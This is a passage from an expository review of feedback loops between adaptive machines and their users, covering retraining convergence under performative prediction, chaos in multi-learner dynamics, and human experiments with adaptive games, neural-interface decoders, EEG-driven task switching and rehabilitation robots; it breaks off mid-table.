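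Gradual responses can also make convergence harder. In another of their examples, habit carries over from round to round. Suppose the need in each round is 1, plus 0.6 times the previous need, plus 0.6 times the current estimate. A one-round test would measure a sensitivity to the model of 0.6, which is below 1. But if the model stays in place, the effect accumulates to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, and retraining every round makes a deviation grow by 20% a round. When γ equals β, Brown and colleagues guarantee convergence only if the sensitivities to the model and to the previous data are both below 0.5. The users in the table also exceed that limit, but frequent retraining converges for them because their carried-over need and their response to help have opposite effects that almost cancel.

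### From convergence to chaos

Full retraining can oscillate or diverge, but it can't be chaotic in the linear examples above. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners that revise their models gradually by a nonlinear rule. Several learners predict the same outcome, which moves in the opposite direction to their predictions. Learner i's influence, λ_i, is how strongly its prediction moves the outcome, and L is the sum of all the learners' influences.

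Each model is a set of non-negative weights on the features that add up to 1. In every round, a learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where the slope is how fast the loss rises with that weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. This method, called exponentiated gradient, corrects the weights by multiplying, as did the rule that led to the Ricker map.

Their first theorem shows that, for fixed influences, there is a learning rate below which the models converge to the performatively stable point from any start with all weights positive. It assumes that no feature is redundant and that fixed points are isolated from one another, along with some milder conditions. The proof first treats the revisions as continuous and shows that a certain quantity falls until the models reach the stable point. It then shows that sufficiently small steps follow nearly the same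 path.

The second theorem covers two features and a shared, fixed learning rate. If each feature's variance outweighs its covariance with the other, the system has **Li-Yorke chaos** when L is above some threshold. Because only the total L matters, adding learners can push the system past the threshold, however small their shared learning rate is. A single learner with enough influence can do the same.

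The proof starts all the learners from the same model, so that they stay identical and one weight x describes them all:

x(t+1) = x/(x + (1 − x)·exp(u(x − v))), where x is the weight in round t

The stable weight is v, and u grows in proportion to η(1 + L). For large u, Piliouras and Yu find a starting weight that rises in the first round and two rounds later is below its initial value. By an earlier theorem, such a sequence implies a three-step cycle, which in turn implies Li-Yorke chaos. Their key lemma does not cover the case where v approaches exactly one half as L grows.

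Another simulation used one learner with v = 0.7 and u = 20η(1 + L). With L = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965 and 0.340, and stays irregular for all 100 rounds plotted. Lower learning rates led to convergence. For L = 14, the slope of the rule at the stable weight gives an upper limit for convergence of about η = 0.032.

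In other runs, the learner estimated the slopes from 10 or 100 random samples. The settings that had converged stayed near the stable weight, and the irregular one stayed irregular, so noise didn't restore convergence. But noise would make any run look irregular, so the noisy runs are weaker evidence of chaos than the exact run.

An influence of 14 means that the outcome shifts by 14 units in the opposite direction for each unit of change in the model. This is very large, since full retraining in the earlier example already failed at 1.2. A total influence of 14 is easier to imagine when many learners affect one outcome, as in Piliouras and Yu's example of hedge funds that predict the same prices and trade on their predictions.

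### What Li-Yorke chaos leaves open

Li-Yorke chaos requires an uncountable set of starting points, called a scrambled set, in which the paths from any two points come arbitrarily close and then move apart infinitely often. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) states that, in the systems it covers, Li-Yorke chaos also implies sensitive dependence on the starting point within some set. Neither property requires its set to be large.

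An uncountable set can have zero total length, so a random start has no chance of landing in it. In *On "observable" Li-Yorke tuples for interval maps*, Bruin and Oprocha (2014) report that every scrambled set has zero length for a broad class of smooth rules, including the one above. Histories from two random starts may still keep approaching each other and separating forever under these rules, so Bruin and Oprocha consider the share of such pairs a better guide to whether anyone would observe the chaos.

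The theorem establishes little about a typical run, as Piliouras and Yu's own formula shows. If L stays at 14 and the learning rate rises from 0.05 to 0.0615, the weight, again starting at 0.2, settles within about ten rounds into a cycle of roughly 0.16, 1.00 and 0.94. The system is formally chaotic, like the Ricker map at R = 3.12, yet this run repeats every three rounds. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same family of rules can produce every behaviour that one-dimensional systems allow.

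Showing that typical runs are chaotic would require other evidence, such as a positive Lyapunov exponent. Real systems go through few rounds of retraining, so they provide little data for finding such evidence. At one retraining a month, the simulation's 100 rounds would take more than eight years.

### Stable signals

Perdomo and colleagues' condition guarantees convergence only when the model's influence is small. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens when that influence is large. It assumes that the expected outcome is a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus ε times the model's prediction. In the assistant example, the stable signal is users' need without help, which is 1.

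Hardt adds a penalty of weight δ on large predictions. Each retraining then multiplies a deviation by ε/(1 + δ) instead of ε, so retraining converges whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.8 and the oscillations shrink toward zero. The penalty also makes the estimate settle at 0.370 instead of the stable value of 0.455, but a developer who knows ε can calculate the stable value from the penalized one.

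Two retrainings are enough to find ε. In this example, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.667 and then to 0.133, so the second change is −0.8 times the first. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives ε = −1.2. The developer can then calculate the stable model without waiting for retraining to converge.

If an assistant only has to rank options, Hardt shows that rescaling its predictions to a fixed size after each retraining also works. The ranking converges towards that of the stable signal however strongly the predictions influence outcomes, provided the influence is positive. Suppose a recommendation's success depends 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. The ranking eventually reflects quality, but by Hardt's bound, shrinking the error tenfold can take about 22 retrainings. The result doesn't cover help that lowers the need it predicts, because that influence is negative.

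The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions generated. If fresh text from a stable source makes up 10% of every training set and the latest model generated the rest, the model's distance from that source halves about every seven rounds. If developers instead keep all old text in a growing pool and 10% of each addition is fresh, each further halving eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

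All of this assumes that the stable signal does not change, but it will drift if practice changes how much help a user needs when working alone. Hardt proves that, with a suitable penalty, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining in that case. However, the model may not settle at a single point, and the method for finding ε from two retrainings no longer works.

### Sensitivity in real users

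Every convergence condition in this theory depends on how strongly users respond to a change in the model, and researchers have rarely measured this. The simulations by Perdomo and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues start from real financial records of 18,357 people, but the applicants' responses come from a formula whose value of ε the researchers chose. Piliouras and Yu used synthetic data, and Hardt's results are proofs. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether users follow a fixed response rule, let alone measure how sensitive it is. They recommend interpreting the guarantees to mean that retraining is sensible if users do not respond too strongly.

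Developers could release two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the distance between the groups' data with the distance between the models. Because ε has to hold for every pair of models, a single comparison gives only a lower bound on ε. It can also miss slow responses. For the users who close half the gap in each step, Hardt's two-retraining method would return −0.1 if the developers retrained after every step, though it would still find the correct stable estimate of 0.455. These users' full response is −1.2, which makes the loop unstable at any retraining interval of four steps or more. A developer who took −0.1 as the full response would see no danger in retraining less often.

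## Experiments that varied how the machine adapts

The theory of two learners predicts that a machine's speed of adaptation affects both whether a pair settles and where. To test this with people, an experimenter must control the machine and know what each person is trying to achieve. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* describes three experiments that meet both conditions. Each gave 20 people a cost to minimize, which a hidden machine helped determine.

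### A game with a hidden machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw a bar on a web page and moved a cursor sideways to keep the bar as small as possible. The cursor's position gave a number h between −1 and 1. An algorithm chose a second number, m, which the participant never saw. The height of the bar depended on the person's cost,

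c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

while the algorithm tried to lower a different cost,

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

Each trial began from a random position. In randomly chosen trials, the software also swapped left and right so people could not memorize a good spot. A session took 10 to 14 minutes.

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when h and m are both zero. The two costs are neither aligned nor directly opposed. Chasnov and colleagues chose them so that each kind of equilibrium would fall at a different point. The costs in this table follow from the two formulas.

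| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Seven speeds

In the first experiment, the machine followed the slope of its own cost, which here means moving part of the way towards the person's latest action:

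m(t+1) = m(t) + α[h(t) − m(t)]

The seven values of α were 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with 60 updates a second. At 0.003 the machine takes 3.8 seconds to close half the gap to a person who holds still, and at 0.1 it takes about a tenth of a second. Each person played two 40-second trials at each value of α, in random order.

At one extreme, α = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, its Nash action, and the person's best reply to that is also −0.2. At the other, α = 1, the machine copied the person at once, so m equalled h and the person's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. This cost is lowest at h = 0.2, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

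People's typical actions moved from the first point to the second as the machine adapted faster. Judging from the published test statistics, the average action was about −0.18 at the slowest rate and 0.19 at the fastest. Neither average differs significantly from the equilibrium predicted for its rate, and each is far from the other equilibrium. The person's cost is 44% lower at the second predicted point than at the first, while the machine's cost is the same at both.

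At the slowest setting, the experimenters fixed the machine's action at one number, so the machine did not adapt. At the fastest, they fixed its rule. Only the human's behavior therefore tests the theory at these two extremes. At the five rates in between, the machine adjusted gradually, and across them the outcome shifted from one equilibrium to the other.

The shift also gives some evidence about how people learn. Under the gradient rule in the theory of two learners, each party treats the other's action as fixed. If people had followed that rule, every positive adaptation rate for the machine would have led to the Nash equilibrium. The participants seem instead to have responded to how the bar changed after they moved, which includes the machine's reaction. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who makes a small trial movement, lets the machine respond, and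 then decides which way to go.

### What the display shows

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with actions in up to two dimensions. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle small. In the main version, the person and the machine each chose two numbers. The person's Nash action was −0.25 on each axis, and the Stackelberg action was +0.25. In each of two smaller versions, one side chose only one number. Thirty people played each version, in 25-second trials at adaptation rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

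Play was again close to the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly. At a rate of 0.01, people's actions ended near the centre of the screen, where the machine's cost is close to its minimum. A designer could therefore get that outcome by setting only the machine's speed, without any model of the user.

Another 30 people saw a small map instead of the circle, a grid of 49 dots around the cursor. The shade of each dot showed what the cost would be if the person moved there. The software calculated these costs as if the machine's action would stay at its current value. The map was therefore accurate when the machine was slow, but misleading when it was fast, because the machine had also moved by the time the person reached a promising dot.

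With the map, people's actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, which is the worse of the two for the person. Their cost also rose at the middle rate of 0.01, instead of falling further as the machine got faster. Isa and colleagues suggest that people rely on the map when they can't anticipate the machine, and on the colour under the cursor when the machine responds quickly. If so, extra information about the cost can lead people to a worse result when that information leaves out the machine's reaction.

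The comparison is complicated by the software's sampling rate, which was 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the map. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, at a rate of 0.01 it adapted two and a half times more slowly in real time with the map. A slower machine also moves play towards the Nash equilibrium, so speed may account for part of the difference. Comparing the displays at rates of 0 and 1, where the sampling frequency should hardly matter, would help to separate the effect of the display from that of speed.

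### A machine that models its user

In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine changed its rule between trials. Within each trial, it followed a straight-line rule, m = Lh plus a constant, and responded to the person immediately. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs.

The second experiment estimated how the person reacts to the machine. The two trials in a pair differed only in the constant. Dividing the change in the person's typical action by the change in the machine's gave L_H, the amount by which the person's action changes for each unit of change in the machine's. The machine then adopted the slope that would be best against such a person:

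L = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H)

The first slope was 1, the copying rule from the first experiment. A person's best reply to it is L_H = −0.2, which gives a new slope of 1.17. The best reply changes with each new slope, and the next slopes are 1.26, 1.30 and 1.33. The sequence approaches 1.35, where each party's conjecture about the other is correct.

After ten rounds, the slopes of both parties were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones, but their actions had moved only part of the way to the predicted values. Based on the test statistics, the person's average action was about 0.25, roughly two thirds of the distance from the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.20 to the predicted 0.28. This shift helped the person and hurt the machine, whose predicted cost more than doubles. Although the machine had estimated its user well, it ended up worse off because it chose the best reply to the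 person's current behaviour without allowing for the person's next change.

### A machine that steers its user

The third experiment did not use a model of the user. The two trials in each pair had slightly different slopes, and the machine compared its cost in each, then changed the slope in the direction that had lowered the cost. This gradually finds a rule under which the person's best response is the one that suits the machine.

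For these costs the rule is m = (5/11)h. Someone who tries every position under it finds the bar smallest at h = 0, which puts both actions at the machine's optimum. The screen doesn't show that a different rule would allow a smaller bar. The previous experiments used rules under which the person could do better, but these participants had never seen those games.

Play moved most of the way to the machine's optimum in ten rounds. The test statistics imply final averages of about 0.04 for the person and 0.03 for the machine, down from predicted starting values of 0.20. Chasnov and colleagues describe this as the machine optimizing its cost at the human's expense. The person's predicted cost does rise from 0.080 at the start to 0.096, but that is still a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, so the steered participants were better off than people playing against a machine that never moves.

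The claim that play reached the optimum is weaker than it looks. It depends on a test that found no significant difference from zero (t = 2.1, P = 0.07). Those figures fit a sample of about ten values, but the paper reports 20 participants. Twenty values with the same average and spread would give a t statistic of about 3, which is significant. The final slope was also about 0.53 instead of 0.45, and this gap was significant even in the published test. Neither problem casts doubt on the steering itself, because the shift away from the starting point was several times larger than the remaining error.

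Several variations gave similar results. When the machine started from a slope of 0 instead of 1, play still moved to the machine's optimum. In a version with eighteen participants, the machine steered play towards nine different targets. Chasnov and colleagues also repeated all three experiments with curved, non-quadratic costs and found the same shifts.

They suggest that people could protect themselves by reasoning at the machine's level, considering how their own behaviour shapes its rule. A machine could then reason one level higher, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely. The experiments showed no sign of this, but participants had little chance to start it because the machine was hidden and each person played for less than seven minutes. It is an open question whether people who know about the machine would resist it, for instance by accepting a larger bar for a few trials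 to teach it a better rule.

### Finding the user's own optimum

The same tools can work in the user's favour. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost function, ½h² + ½m², but the machine had no access to it and could only observe the person's actions.

The algorithm keeps a running guess of the best pair of actions, ĥ and m̂. In the simplest game, it alternates between two kinds of trial. In one, the machine holds its action at m̂, and the person's choice becomes the new ĥ. In the other, the machine's action moves with the person's, following m = m̂ + (h − ĥ). The person can now make the circle smaller by shifting the machine's action, and does so unknowingly. The machine's final action becomes the new m̂.

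Suppose ĥ is already correct at 0 but m̂ is 0.65 when it should be 0. In the second kind of trial, m = 0.65 + h, and the person's cost is lowest at h = −0.325. The machine's action is then 0.325, which is half its former error, and the next three rounds reduce it to 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04.

Eighty people played the game with one number each, ten starting from each of eight wrong guesses. Another 20 people played each of three versions with more dimensions. The machine's guesses approached the optimum in all four games, and in the simplest one they stayed close to the simulated path. People found the two-dimensional task harder, so Isa and colleagues lengthened its trials from 10 to 25 seconds.

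The study's screening of participants favoured the algorithm. Before, during and after the main trials, people had to bring the cursor close to the best position in a test trial, and anyone who failed five times had to leave. The algorithm relies on people finding the best reply, so the screening removed those with whom the algorithm was most likely to fail. The chosen cost is also an easy one, because the person's best action is the same for any action the machine holds fixed. Isa and colleagues mention pilot tests in which the algorithm also converged with the costs from the two earlier studies, but give no data.

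Isa and colleagues name the prescribed cost as the main limitation. The circle showed each participant's cost exactly and immediately, which hardly any real assistant can do. Someone walking in an exoskeleton has to feel the difference between two settings and may care about comfort as well as energy. If people can't tell which of two settings has the lower cost, their behaviour gives the algorithm little information. Isa and colleagues propose walking as the next test, because there is good evidence that people minimize the energy they use per distance, which researchers can measure from their breathing.

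### Whether these games could have oscillated

All the results so far concern where play settles. The published graphs from the first three experiments show each trial's typical action and histograms of actions, but not how an action changed during a trial. A participant who swung evenly around an equilibrium would have had a median action close to it and would have counted as a success. Chasnov and colleagues have published their recordings, sampled 60 times a second, so other researchers could look for such swings.

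The theory gives little reason to expect lasting swings. In the first game, the person's best reply rises by a third of a unit when the machine's action rises by one, and the machine's best reply rises by one unit when the person's action does. The product pq, in the earlier notation for two learners, is therefore +1/3. When this product is positive and below 1, deviations die out at any pair of learning rates up to 1. They can change sign from round to round if both parties take large steps, but they still fade. The amplifying machine that produced growing swings in the earlier example had a product of −3.

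The games in Isa and colleagues' 2024 study are a little more varied. The published cost functions give a product of 0.10 when both sides choose two numbers, −0.19 when only the machine does, and −0.47 when only the person does. A negative product allows damped swings even when both sides take small steps. At −0.47, the swings would grow only if 1/α + 1/β were below 1.47, but that sum is at least 2 when neither rate exceeds 1.

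The slower loops between trials were just as stable. Near its end point, each round of the second experiment should halve the remaining deviation of the slope, and each round of the third should leave about 65% of it. The algorithm that seeks the human optimum also halves its error. Each of these loops multiplies the error by a positive number below 1, so in theory they all approach their end points smoothly. The experiments confirm that people settle where theory predicts in a stable game, but they can't show what people do in a game that is unstable in theory. An experimenter could test that with the same bar and mouse by choosing costs with a product near −3.

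These calculations leave out reaction time, which could make even a stable game oscillate. One participant in the first experiment wrote that the task "was abusable if you kept your cursor still". Keeping still would hide an oscillation, because a person who stops moving has opened the feedback loop. A participant in the second experiment found it frustrating that the block moved too fast to respond to. This could describe an oscillation, or just a fast rule that the person had not yet learned.

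*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports how an adaptive machine's estimate of its user changed over time. Ten people tracked a target with a controller that continually estimated how much weight each of them gave to position errors. On instruction, they worked actively for 60 seconds and stayed passive for 60 seconds, in either order. During the active phase, the estimated weight rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds for every participant. During the passive phase, it fell quickly and stayed low. This is direct evidence that the machine's estimate settled after a change in behaviour that the experimenter had ordered. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people eased off in response to the assistance itself.

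### Controlling a cursor with forearm muscles

The participant in the bar game uses a mouse, which works the same way in every trial, whereas a brain or muscle interface adapts how it interprets the user's signals. Engineers have long used adaptive decoders to set up these interfaces for new users and to correct for day-to-day changes in the recordings, usually without modelling what the user was learning at the same time. Merel and colleagues' 2013 simulations of co-adaptation broadly resembled experiments, but they did not settle whether such a model could predict how a design choice would affect real users.

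Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tested this with a strip of electrodes taped to the forearm. The electrodes record muscle activity, a decoder turns the signals into a cursor velocity, and the participant tries to keep the cursor on a moving target. *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* reports the experiment, which had 14 participants. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), a University of Washington article.

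Madduri varied the decoder's starting settings, its learning rate and a penalty on its "effort" that discourages large settings. Users' tracking improved with all the starting settings, and the choice of settings did not affect performance. The learning rate affected both how well users tracked the target and how they learned, and Madduri concludes that it can disrupt co-adaptation. The penalty changed how much effort users made but not how well they tracked.

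The last result is surprising at first, because more effort might be expected to bring better control. A simplified version of the problem shows how the two can separate. Suppose the user produces a signal e, the decoder multiplies it by d, and the cursor should move at a speed of 1. Both parties dislike tracking error, and each also has a penalty on its own size:

f_user = (1 − de)² + λ_u·e²

f_decoder = (1 − de)² + λ_d·d²

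At the Nash equilibrium, de = 1 − √(λ_u·λ_d) and e² = de·√(λ_d/λ_u). With both penalties at 0.01, the cursor moves at 0.99 and the user's signal is 0.995. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.04, the decoder amplifies less and the user makes up nearly all the difference. The cursor slows only to 0.98, but the user's signal rises to 1.40. Someone who looked only at the tracking error would hardly notice that the user was working about 40% harder.

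This example is a potential game, the kind Madduri uses to model the interface. In such a game the user and decoder in effect share one goal, here to reduce the sum of the tracking error and both penalties, so they can't keep cycling if they take small steps. They may still have several places to settle. Reversing the signs of both d and e leaves the cursor's movement unchanged, so a user and decoder can perform equally well with opposite conventions. With many muscles there are many more such combinations, which may be why Madduri found that the starting decoder slightly influenced which pairing of user and decoder emerged but did not affect performance.

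Large adaptation steps can make even a potential game oscillate. Near the equilibrium, user and decoder both correct the same tracking error. If the user alone would remove 90% of that error in a round, a slow decoder that removes another 20% overshoots slightly and leaves −0.1 times the old error. A decoder that refits completely removes another 100%, so the next error is −0.9 times the old one and the pair oscillates for many rounds.

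In Madduri's game model, the decoder's learning rate affects whether the user and decoder converge to an equilibrium, and the penalty affects where that equilibrium lies. The experiment broadly supports both predictions, since the rate changed performance and learning while the penalty changed effort. Madduri also fitted an encoder, a model of how each user produced muscle signals. The fitted encoders could reconstruct the cursor's position and velocity, and they showed that users adapted both within and between trials.

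That measurement may be the most useful part of the work for studying stability. Researchers can use a series of fitted encoders to tell whether a user has settled on a rule or keeps changing it to follow the decoder, if the trials are long enough to fit each encoder reliably. They can't tell this from good tracking alone.

Gillam quotes Amy Orsborn, one of the senior researchers, as saying that the design of co-adaptive interfaces had until then been "always ad hoc". The experiment involved 14 people and one tracking task, so it is safer to say that the framework predicted which design choices mattered in this case than to say, as the article does, that the experiment validated it. Participants differed, for example in the cursor speeds they chose, and a designer has to know whether a prediction holds for the individual who will wear the device. A person with a weak or missing forearm muscle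 may have far fewer combinations to choose from. Meta Reality Labs Research, part of a company that sells a muscle-sensing wristband, helped to fund the study, and Orsborn advises Meta Reality Labs.

### Whether fast updates impede learning

Madduri's results show that the decoder's learning rate matters to the user, but not that a faster decoder is always worse. In the cursor experiment by Müller and colleagues, mid-range rates worked best, so a decoder could also be too slow. These findings support a narrower claim than the warning engineers often give, that a decoder shouldn't update too fast because users can't learn a mapping that keeps changing.

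In the bar game, the fastest machine was the best for the user. This is consistent with the warning, because "fast" in the game describes how quickly the machine changes its action, not its rule. A machine that copies the person within a sixtieth of a second always follows the same rule, m = h, so to the participant it behaves like a fixed tool with an unusual response. Machines at medium speeds are harder to learn because the effect of a movement depends on how long the person waits before judging it.

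The second and third experiments did change the rule, every 20 seconds, and people kept up. In the second, the machine's estimates of people's reactions matched the theory in every round, which would be unlikely if participants had still been searching for a good reply when the trial ended. But participants had to choose only one number, and a bar immediately showed them the result. Learning to control a cursor with many muscles takes much longer.

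Whether a machine adapts quickly or slowly therefore depends on how the time between rule changes compares with the time the user needs to learn a new rule. Twenty seconds between changes is slow for a sideways movement of the mouse but may be very fast for a new pattern of muscle activity. None of these experiments lasted long enough to find the limit on adaptation speed for a device that someone wears every day, where the user's skill, tiredness and signals would all change between updates.

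## Experiments with systems that sense workload or effort

In the bar game and the muscle-controlled cursor, the machine responded to signals that people produced on purpose. Other systems infer conditions that people don't deliberately signal, such as overload, boredom or weakness, from brain activity, mistakes or movement, and change their help within seconds or by the next attempt.

### A task that changes hands with brain activity

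*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes a loop that uses a person's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to pass a task between the person and a computer. Pope worked at NASA, and researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia continued the experiments. In their version, the task is to keep a drifting circle on a cross. The person steers with a joystick in manual mode and watches the computer steer in automatic mode.

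The software calculates the engagement index by dividing the power of beta brain waves (13–22 cycles a second) by the combined power of alpha waves (8–13) and theta waves (4–8). Beta waves tend to strengthen when someone is alert and busy, while alpha and theta waves tend to strengthen when someone is relaxed or drowsy.

Under negative feedback, the computer takes over the task when the index is high and returns it when the index is low. Positive feedback reverses this rule, so a bored person gets even less to do. The positive rule would be undesirable in a cockpit, but comparing the two rules tests whether the index responds to the task. An index unrelated to the task would still cross the switching threshold, but equally often under either rule. If steering raises the index, the negative rule drives it back towards the threshold after each switch, while the positive rule drives it further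 away. More switches under negative feedback therefore indicate that changing who does the task changes the person's index, which completes the feedback loop.

A loop with only two modes can't settle at the threshold, because neither mode holds the index there. In an illustrative model, the index heads for one unit above the threshold in manual mode and one unit below it in automatic mode, covering 63% of the remaining distance every 10 seconds. Each switch comes 10 seconds after the index crosses the threshold, roughly the lag of a 20-second average. Under negative feedback, the model switches modes every 15 seconds, and the index swings 0.63 units either side of the threshold. Under positive feedback, it stays in one mode for ever. Pope and colleagues call the expected behaviour under negative feedback "stable operation", but strictly speaking the model's steady alternation is a limit cycle.

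Of the indices they tried, beta/(alpha + theta) showed the expected contrast most strongly. Freeman (1995) reports in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* that only six people took part. He repeated the test with 36 people, assigning 12 to each of three indices and running three 16-minute trials with each person. With beta/(alpha + theta), negative feedback produced more switches in all three trials. The other two indices, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, gave no consistent difference.

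Freeman had usable tracking data from 18 people. Their average steering error was 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03). This improvement did not differ significantly between the indices, even though two of them had failed the switching test, so its cause is unclear. But with six people per index, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Freeman's rule depended on whether the index was rising or falling, so the computer could take over from a drowsy person who had become slightly less drowsy. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, instead compared the index with each person's resting average, using a 20-second window that moved forward every 2 seconds. Twelve people worked for 16 minutes under each kind of feedback. Negative feedback produced an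 average of 68.9 switches, or one every 14 seconds, and positive feedback produced 50.8, or one every 19 seconds.

The difference is statistically significant but modest. In the noise-free model, positive feedback produces no lasting alternation, so the 51 switches must have come from fluctuations that the task mode did not cause. The totals also don't show whether the switches under negative feedback came at regular intervals, as they would in a limit cycle.

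Another result mostly follows from the experiment's design, though it looks like strong confirmation. Under negative feedback, the index averaged about 12 in automatic mode and 8 in manual mode, and under positive feedback the pattern reversed. The negative rule selects automatic mode whenever the index is above its baseline, so the index would be higher in automatic mode even if it were pure noise. Only the number of switches between modes tests whether the mode affects the index.

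### Whether the timing of the help matters

Frequent changes of mode might help by themselves, for instance by keeping people awake. To check this, Prinzel and colleagues gave 12 more people the first group's exact switching schedules, regardless of their own brain activity. Another 12 people received about the same number of switches at random times. The averages below cover both kinds of feedback.

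| Schedule of switches | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the person's own EEG | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Copied from someone else | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The first group's advantage came from negative feedback, under which it tracked better and reported less workload than anyone else. This is better evidence of the loop's effect than the switch counts, because the copied schedules kept the switching the same and removed only its connection to the person.

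A later experiment did not find the same benefit. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, added a fuel-management task, a monitoring task and a set of dials to remember. They analysed 36 people, half with switching driven by their own EEG and half with copied schedules. Tracking error was 29.8 with the person's own EEG and 28.1 with a copied schedule, and neither this difference nor the one in workload was significant. People who tend to trust automation remembered the dials poorly on a copied schedule, but those whose own EEG drove the switching did not. One possible reason for the weaker result is that the index measures general engagement, which the fuel task could raise, while the loop adjusted only the tracking task.

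### When switching becomes a burden

Each time the task returns, the person has to pick up the joystick and work out what the circle is doing. Prinzel and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the task switched between the person and the automation on a fixed schedule. In one, six pilots tracked better when the task switched every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60, with no difference in workload. In the other, nine people also tracked best at 15 seconds, but they rated that schedule as more work. Their brains also responded later and more weakly to tones in the first five seconds after a switch.

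In Prinzel and colleagues' experiment, control of the task switched between the person and the automation about every 14 seconds under negative feedback, yet people whose own EEG drove the switching reported the least workload. The burden of switching therefore seems to depend on its timing as well as its frequency.

Deciding when to switch also takes effort. In the second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, some people could press a key to automate the tracking task for 10 seconds, while others received copies of those people's automation schedules. Workload averaged 73.5 for those who controlled the key and 60.5 for those who didn't, and the people with the key also managed the fuel less well. Those who pressed it more often had larger tracking errors and higher workload. This correlation doesn't show that switching caused the errors, because people had been told to press the key when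 they felt their performance slipping. The reported statistics also treat three trials from each of 18 people as 54 separate observations, which overstates the precision.

A designer can reduce switching in several ways. A **dead zone** is a range of readings to which the assistant doesn't respond. If the level of help can vary smoothly, the loop can come to rest anywhere in that range. If the assistant has only two modes, it keeps its current mode while readings stay in the range. This is hysteresis, the rule described earlier for an agent that switches strategies. A **minimum dwell time** prevents another switch until a set time has passed. The table applies these rules to the illustrative two-mode loop.

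| Switching rule | Time between switches | Largest deviation of the index |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 15 s | 0.63 |
| Hysteresis, 0.3 units either side | 19 s | 0.74 |
| Hysteresis, 0.5 units either side | 23 s | 0.82 |
| At least 30 s in each mode | 30 s | 0.91 |

These rules make the oscillation slower and wider but don't stop it, so the person spends longer overloaded or bored before the task is reassigned. They are more useful against noise. A band wider than the usual fluctuations prevents a burst of switches when the index hovers near the threshold. A dwell time also limits such bursts, however large the noise, but an operator who suddenly becomes overloaded has to wait for the dwell time to end.

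In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, each spell of automation lasted 10 seconds, which amounted to a dwell time in one of the two modes, but they did not compare different lengths. Freeman had written that researchers still had to test the length of the averaging window, the update rate and the size of change needed for a switch.

### Robots that withdraw their help

Someone recovering from a stroke may need a robot's help to complete a movement, but too much help leaves the person with little to learn. In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) propose that a good training robot should yield to the patient's force, help complete the movement, and give only the minimum assistance necessary. In a related conference paper, *Real-time computer modeling of weakness following stroke optimizes robotic assistance*,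 Wolbrecht and colleagues note that a patient can't influence a stiff robot and suspect that this inhibits learning. A very stiff robot in effect opens the feedback loop, because the arm follows the same path whether or not the patient tries.

*Robotic movement training as an optimization problem* derives a rule for assisting only as needed. The robot increases its help in response to errors and lets part of its existing help fade after each attempt. In a simple version of the model, a movement needs a force d, the patient supplies h, the robot supplies m, and the error e is whatever is missing:

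e(t) = d − h(t) − m(t)

h(t+1) = f_H·h(t) + g_H·e(t)

m(t+1) = f_R·m(t) + g_R·e(t)

Here g_H and g_R set how strongly the patient and robot respond to an error. The forgetting factors f_H and f_R are the shares of their previous force that the patient and robot carry over to the next attempt, so a higher value means less forgetting. The table shows where the pair settles for the illustrative values d = 10, f_H = 0.9 and g_H = g_R = 0.2.

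| Robot's forgetting factor | Patient's force | Robot's force | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 5.88 | 1.18 | 2.94 |
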